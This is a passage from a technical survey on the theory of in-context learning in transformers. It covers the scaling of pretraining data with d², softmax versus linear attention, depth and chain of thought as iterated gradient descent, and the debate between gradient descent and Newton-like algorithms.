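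The two results agree in the limit. The best linear predictor of f(w·x) is a₁w·x, and its error is ρ plus the mean square of the remainder. With isotropic tasks, the head cannot get below this error, but it approaches it as prompts and pretraining data grow if there are more tasks than dimensions. The later paper adds the error for finite prompts and pretraining data, including the effects of k and n. Its derivation relies on the partly heuristic formulas for linear tasks and requires that the task vectors not concentrate in a few directions.

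The head's linear output causes the floor, since b still reveals the direction of w whenever a₁ is not zero. In the classification model of Rysmakhanov and colleagues, a label is 1 with probability given by a sigmoid of w·x, and the linear term of that sigmoid determines the strength of the signal in b. But their model also applies a fixed sigmoid to the head's output, which supplies the nonlinearity that the head lacks. With unlimited examples and pretraining prompts and no penalty, the model therefore recovers the exact probabilities.

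## Softmax attention, deeper transformers and language models

Lu and colleagues expected the linear head's scaling rules to hold in full transformers, in particular the rule that pretraining data must grow in proportion to d², and they trained several larger models to check. They do not expect the head's algorithm to carry over.

### Tests of the scaling rules

Besides the full linear attention layer described earlier, Lu and colleagues trained three softmax models in the same way, again with input dimensions of 20, 40 and 80. The first was a single attention layer, the second had two blocks and the third had three. Each block was a softmax attention layer followed by a small feed-forward network. Every prompt had a new task vector and as many examples as input dimensions, and the noise variance was 0.01.

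All the models showed double descent. The researchers located the peak by looking for the dataset size at which the training error rises sharply because the model can no longer fit every label. They then fitted this size as a power of d.

| Model | Fitted power of d | Growth in data when d quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of the linear head | 2 | 16-fold |
| Linear attention with full V, K and Q | 1.87 | 13-fold |
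| Softmax attention only | 1.66 | 10-fold |
| Two blocks | 2.13 | 19-fold |
| Three blocks | 2.08 | 18-fold |

The power for softmax attention alone is noticeably low, but a fit over so few dimensions is not very precise. The error curves for different d also roughly coincided when plotted against n/d², although the two-block model deviated when data were plentiful.

We can infer little from these results about the algorithm the models learned. Each block has three attention matrices and two feed-forward matrices, all about d × d, for a total of roughly 5d² weights. A model with that many weights should become unable to fit every label at a dataset size proportional to d², whatever algorithm it learned. This argument gives no reason to expect d² scaling for a transformer whose size stays fixed as d grows, like the one Garg and colleagues trained.

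The rule also depends on how many queries each prompt contains. Bordelon and colleagues made the number of queries per prompt proportional to d, so each prompt supplies many equations for Γ. With isotropic inputs, the number of prompts needed for pretraining is then proportional to d instead of d². Garg and colleagues likewise trained their transformer to predict every label in a prompt.

Lu and colleagues tested task diversity on the two-block model, using 10d² prompts. The gap between new and seen tasks depended on k/d, as in the theory, and approached zero with fewer than one task per dimension. They suggest that the two-block model may need fewer tasks than the linear head. With fewer than d tasks, the linear head discards the directions missing from pretraining. The two-block model must have generalized to those directions, unless it also predicted seen tasks poorly.

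Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues also tested the misalignment measure, which predicts how badly a head will do on tasks from a different distribution. They trained a two-layer softmax transformer with feed-forward layers on 20-dimensional inputs. The variance of its pretraining tasks fell off as a power law across directions, and they tested it on steeper and flatter power laws and on tasks confined to a few directions. The rank correlation between the measure and the transformer's error was 0.99, where 1 means that the test distributions have the same order by both.

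A simplified version of their measure reached 0.98, and the simpler tr(C_test C_train⁻¹)/d reached 0.96. Centered kernel alignment, a general measure of similarity, reached only 0.39. Most of the ordering therefore follows from whether the test tasks lie in directions that were strong in pretraining, and many learning methods would do better on such tasks. A rank correlation also ignores the size of the errors, so it could still have been 0.99 if the transformer had been far more accurate than the linear head.

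### When softmax attention becomes linear

For one kind of prompt, there is a mathematical reason to expect softmax attention to behave like linear attention. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Λ, and softmax gives an input x a weight proportional to exp(u·x), where the vector u depends on the query. Multiplying a Gaussian density by exp(u·x) and rescaling it produces the same Gaussian with its mean moved from 0 to Λu. In an infinitely long prompt, the weighted average of the labels is therefore

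w·Λu

If u is a matrix times the query input, this is linear in the query, and a linear head with the same weights gives the same output.

The first section showed that softmax attention could not predict 4 from a prompt whose largest label was 2. A long prompt with Gaussian inputs avoids this limit because some of the inputs lie far along the query's direction and have correspondingly large labels.

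In *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, Boursier and Boyer prove that as prompts get longer, a softmax head's output approaches its infinite-prompt limit, and so do the gradients, which determine how the weights change in training. Starting from the special weights that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett used, a softmax head trained by gradient flow on long enough prompts gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error, for inputs with any invertible covariance. The theorem gives no explicit prompt length, and the constants in its bounds depend on the dimension.

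A rough calculation shows why the length could be a problem. Softmax concentrates its weight on a few inputs, so ℓ examples average out noise only about as well as

ℓ · exp(−uᵀΛu)

equally weighted ones. With 20-dimensional inputs of unit variance and u equal to a typical query, the exponential is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The head can avoid this by making u smaller and scaling up the values to compensate. But the weights are then nearly equal, and the head also scales up the plain average of the labels, which is pure noise in a finite prompt. Two heads with opposite signs of u could cancel that average, but one head has to compromise.

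In Boursier and Boyer's experiments, linear attention always had a lower error than a single softmax head. The difference narrowed as prompts got longer, and both errors approached the noise level. The inputs had only five dimensions, and the theorem does not cover the case in the exact theory of the linear head, where ℓ grows in proportion to d.

The limit also depends on the inputs being Gaussian. If every entry of an input is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average input under softmax weights has entries tanh(uⱼ), which stay between −1 and 1 however large the query is. For these inputs, softmax attention is close to linear only when u is small.

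### A softmax at the output

The classification model of Rysmakhanov and colleagues uses linear attention and applies a softmax only at the output. With two classes, this softmax is the sigmoid described in the previous section.

The amount of pretraining data still scales with d², but the critical amount is larger. If some Γ gives a positive output for every prompt labelled 1 and a negative output for every prompt labelled 0, doubling Γ makes every prediction more confident and lowers the training loss, so without a penalty the best Γ is infinitely large. For labels that are pure coin flips, a classical result puts the limit at two data points per unknown, or about 2d² prompts. Labels that carry a signal are easier to separate, so the limit is higher. Rysmakhanov and colleagues calculated this limit, and it matched the point where errors rose sharply in simulations with 64-dimensional inputs.

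They also studied calibration. A calibrated model is right about 80% of the predictions to which it gives a probability of 80%. Adding pretraining prompts reduces the random deviations in Γ, but it can also take the head from underconfidence to overconfidence, so lower error doesn't guarantee better calibration.

The theory's predictions closely matched the outputs of a linear attention layer with fully trained V, K and Q, but matched those of a trained softmax attention layer less well. Before the sigmoid, the softmax layer's outputs varied less than both the theory's predictions and the true values. Its loss was lower than the theoretical linear head's with 5d² pretraining prompts but higher with 20d². The researchers present these experiments as preliminary.

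### Depth as repeated refinement

A single linear head takes one gradient step from zero. In a deeper model, each layer can update the label entry in every column of the embedding matrix. In the example columns, the label yᵢ becomes the residual yᵢ − ŵ·xᵢ, where ŵ is the current estimate of the task vector. The next layer computes the average product of residual and input, which is the gradient step from ŵ.

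Bordelon and colleagues analyse networks whose layers all use the same matrix. For isotropic inputs, gradient flow from zero makes this matrix a multiple of the identity, so the network runs plain gradient descent on the prompt with one step per layer. Along a direction where the prompt's inputs have variance λ, t steps of size η leave a fraction (1 − ηλ)ᵗ of the task vector's component unlearned. Without noise, the error is the average of (1 − ηλ)²ᵗ over directions.

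If the inputs have unit variance, the best step size for large d is α/(1 + α) regardless of the number of steps, where α is the number of examples per dimension. The table gives the resulting errors as fractions of the label variance.

| Examples per dimension | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | Unlimited layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0 |
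| 2 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.016 | 0.0008 | 0 |

The paper gives the one-layer error as 1/(1 + α)², but its general formula gives 1/(1 + α), which matches the single-head theory. Networks that Bordelon and colleagues trained on 32-dimensional inputs reached final errors close to the theoretical values.

Depth can explain much of the difference between the linear head and Garg and colleagues' transformer. At two examples per dimension, the most their prompts contained, the best single head leaves about a third of the label variance unexplained, while four layers leave 8%. At one example per dimension, adding layers reduces the error slowly because the prompt contains very little information about some directions. The error after t layers is then roughly 1/√(πt), so halving it takes four times as many layers.

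For very long prompts, extra layers bring no benefit if the inputs always have the same covariance, because one layer can already predict perfectly. Depth also changes what happens when the inputs in use are c times their usual size. With t layers, the squared error is

(c² − 1)²ᵗ

times the label variance. For inputs that are 20% too large, a second layer lowers the error from 0.19 to 0.04. For doubled inputs it raises the error from 9 to 81, because each step overshoots and the next one makes the mistake worse.

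If the directions in which the inputs vary most rotate randomly from prompt to prompt, one layer is no longer enough, and gradient flow again trains the network to perform plain gradient descent. Suppose the variance along the i-th direction is proportional to i⁻ᵛ. Gradient descent needs about iᵛ steps to learn that direction, so a deeper network learns more directions, but a network of width N can learn at most N of them. Bordelon and colleagues find that the best depth at a fixed computing budget grows like Nᵛ. For v = 1.5, a network twice as wide should have almost three times as many layers.

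Greater depth also lowered the error of softmax transformers trained with Adam, although the theory does not cover them.

### Chain of thought as repeated estimation

Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, a procedure called chain of thought. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, model it with a single linear attention layer that the user runs repeatedly. The layer outputs an estimate of the task vector, which joins the prompt as a new column, and the layer runs again:

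ŵₜ₊₁ = ŵₜ + A · (average of (yᵢ − ŵₜ·xᵢ)xᵢ)

for inputs scaled to unit variance. A is a learned d × d matrix. Pretraining fits it by ridge regression so that one step from zero comes as close as possible to the true task vector, and the repetition happens only in use.

Because the training target is the whole task vector, each prompt gives d equations for the d² entries of A, so about d prompts, each with its own task, are enough to determine A. With unlimited tasks and no noise, A is α/(1 + α) times the identity, so the table of errors for layers also applies to reasoning steps.

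With a limited number of tasks, A contains random errors, and using it repeatedly can amplify them. Takanami and Pehlevan calculate a critical number of pretraining tasks per dimension. Below it, the error may fall at first but eventually grows with every further step, which they call overthinking. Without label noise, their formula for the critical number κ_c simplifies to

```
κ_c  =  1 + (3α + 1)/(1 − α)         for α below 1
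κ_c  =  1 + (α + 3)/(α(α − 1))       for α above 1
```

The next table shows what happens to a model pretrained on five tasks per dimension. Always estimating zero would give an error of 1.

| Examples per dimension α | Critical number of tasks per dimension | Error after many steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | levels off at 1.07 |
| 0.8 | 18 | grows without limit |
| 2 | 3.5 | falls to zero |
| 10 | 1.1 | falls to zero |

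More examples can thus make a stable procedure unstable. Near one example per dimension, the prompt contains very little information about some directions. Even a perfect A would hardly reduce the error in those directions, so there is probably little room for mistakes in A. With fewer examples than dimensions, no number of steps can recover the missing information, so the error levels off above zero.

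When the number of tasks is below the critical number κ_c, the model should stop early. As the number of tasks approaches κ_c, the best number of steps grows in inverse proportion to the remaining distance, and the error at that point falls like one over the square root of the number of steps. One condition in the derivation lacks a rigorous proof, but the formulas agree closely with simulations.

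Takanami and Pehlevan then trained full linear and softmax attention models on 50-dimensional inputs and ran them for 20 steps. Both showed the same three behaviors: steady improvement, levelling off and overthinking. The softmax model improved more slowly, possibly because its weights must add up to one, which limits the size of each update.

Each step in this model is a complete numerical estimate of w, so it is more like an iteration of a solver than a step in a written argument. Pretraining includes no intermediate steps. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) examines the opposite case, in which linear and softmax attention learn from a teacher's successive gradient descent estimates.

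### The case for gradient descent

Many theorists conclude that transformers learn in context by gradient descent, based on results like these and the one-step results of von Oswald and colleagues and Ahn and colleagues. *Context Collapse* (2026) builds on the idea that each layer takes one gradient descent step, which makes a network with the same weights in every layer natural to study.

Work from 2026 has added some support. When Takanami and Pehlevan trained every weight of their linear model, the blocks that the theory fixes in advance ended up close to their assumed values or remained negligible. Rysmakhanov and colleagues cite a paper by Zhang and Cao that extends the account to logistic regression, with normalised gradient descent.

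This evidence is strongest for linear attention, where the architecture leads to gradient steps. A full transformer can implement many more algorithms, and Lu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had no clear consensus on which one such models use for regression.

### Evidence for faster methods

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023), Fu, Chen and colleagues argue that full transformers learn something closer to Newton's method. They trained the GPT-2 model that Garg and colleagues used and compared its layers with the iterations of two algorithms.

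Their Newton method builds up an inverse of the matrix in the least squares formula. In one dimension, let s be the number to invert and m the current guess at 1/s. Each iteration replaces m by

2m − m²s

If ms falls short of 1 by a fraction e, the next Newton iteration reduces the shortfall to e². Gradient descent multiplies the shortfall by the same factor at every step. Starting from a shortfall of 0.9, five Newton iterations reduce it to 0.03, whereas five gradient steps with a factor of 0.9 reduce it to 0.53.

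Fu and colleagues retrained the transformer's final output layer separately at each depth to measure how well each layer could already predict. Between the third and eighth layers, the error fell at an accelerating rate, like that of Newton's method. Each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations, and some layers made as much as hundreds of gradient steps. A 24-layer model showed the same pattern. In LSTMs, an older kind of network without attention, predictions did not improve from one layer to the next.

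They also tested inputs that vary far more in some directions than in others. Gradient descent is slow on such problems, but the transformer was hardly affected. They drew a new covariance matrix for each prompt, so a stored preconditioner would not have been enough if those matrices differed widely. This result is therefore better evidence about the algorithm than a close match on isotropic inputs, where many methods work well.

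Transformers can at least express Newton's method. Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer can run k iterations with k layers plus a constant number of extra layers. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that two layers of linear attention, without softmax or a feed-forward network, are enough for one iteration of Newton's method for matrix inversion. With additional ReLU layers, linear attention can also approximate second-order methods for logistic regression.

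The two sides are closer than they appear. A layer can change the stored example inputs as well as the labels, shrinking the inputs along the directions where they vary most, which makes the problem easier for the next gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues had already observed corrections of this kind, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues showing that such a variant of gradient descent can match the speed of Newton's method. Whether this variant counts as gradient descent is partly a matter of definition. Bordelon and colleagues' simplified network can change only the labels, so its agreement with plain gradient descent is not evidence against faster methods in full transformers.

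The transformer that Fu and colleagues studied converges too quickly to be running plain gradient descent with one step per layer. This does not show that the network computes Newton's sequence of inverses, because their similarity measures compare predictions and the weight vectors implied by them, and another fast method could produce similar predictions and weights.

### Objections from language models

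All of these models were trained on regression prompts. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that language models learn to predict the next word of ordinary text, which is not arranged as input-label pairs followed by a query. A proof that suitable weights exist, or that regression training finds them, therefore does not establish what a language model does.

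Shen and colleagues compared the hand-built weights of von Oswald and colleagues with those of LLaMa-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. At that size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero, but LLaMa-7B's actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero. Shen and colleagues also tracked GPT-J, another language model, through part of its training. The model's ability to classify news articles from examples stayed about the same while its weights kept changing.

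Neither observation is decisive. Rotating the coordinates in which a network stores its vectors can fill a sparse matrix with nonzero entries without changing any prediction. The weights can also change while their effect stays the same, since many choices of K and Q have the same product. A better test would compare what the matrices do to the relevant information, but it is much harder to say where a language model stores an "input" or a "label".

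A stronger objection concerns the order of the examples. Full-batch gradient descent averages over all examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMa-7B eight labelled news articles in ten different orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied. The model's sensitivity to order differed from that of gradient descent and two common variants, stochastic gradient descent and Adam. The linear head in this theory averages the products of labels and inputs, so its prediction doesn't depend on their order, and it fails to capture the known order sensitivity of language models.

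In further tests on several datasets, Shen and colleagues found that learning from a prompt and fine-tuning by gradient descent changed the model's outputs in different ways. These tests bear most directly on the claim that a prompt acts like fine-tuning the network's own weights. In the regression theory, gradient descent instead adjusts an estimate of w inside the network, and a language model could be similarly adjusting an internal model that nobody has identified. That weaker claim is harder to test and to refute. Shen and colleagues call the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent an open hypothesis.

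### Learning in context without attention

Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, showed that a multilayer perceptron (MLP) can learn regression in context without attention. An MLP consists only of fully connected layers with a simple nonlinear function between them. It receives the whole prompt as one long list of numbers.

The task requires multiplying labels by inputs, and attention does this directly. An MLP has to obtain the products from its nonlinear function. If a layer could square its inputs, for example, it could use

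ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4

and practical functions can approximate this. Lu and colleagues suggest that the multiplication built into linear attention is the minimum needed for regression in context, but they limit the claim to simplifications of their own model. They leave open whether networks without it need more data.

An attention head treats every example the same way, so it has to learn only once how to combine a label with its input. An ordinary MLP has separate weights for each position in the prompt, so it must learn from the data that the order of the examples is irrelevant. With 20-dimensional inputs and 40 examples, its first layer receives 860 numbers. The MLP also needs new weights to accept a longer prompt.

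Letey, Lu and colleagues found that linear attention alone cannot learn the nonlinear part of a task. Full transformers also have feed-forward layers, which are small MLPs and could learn that part.
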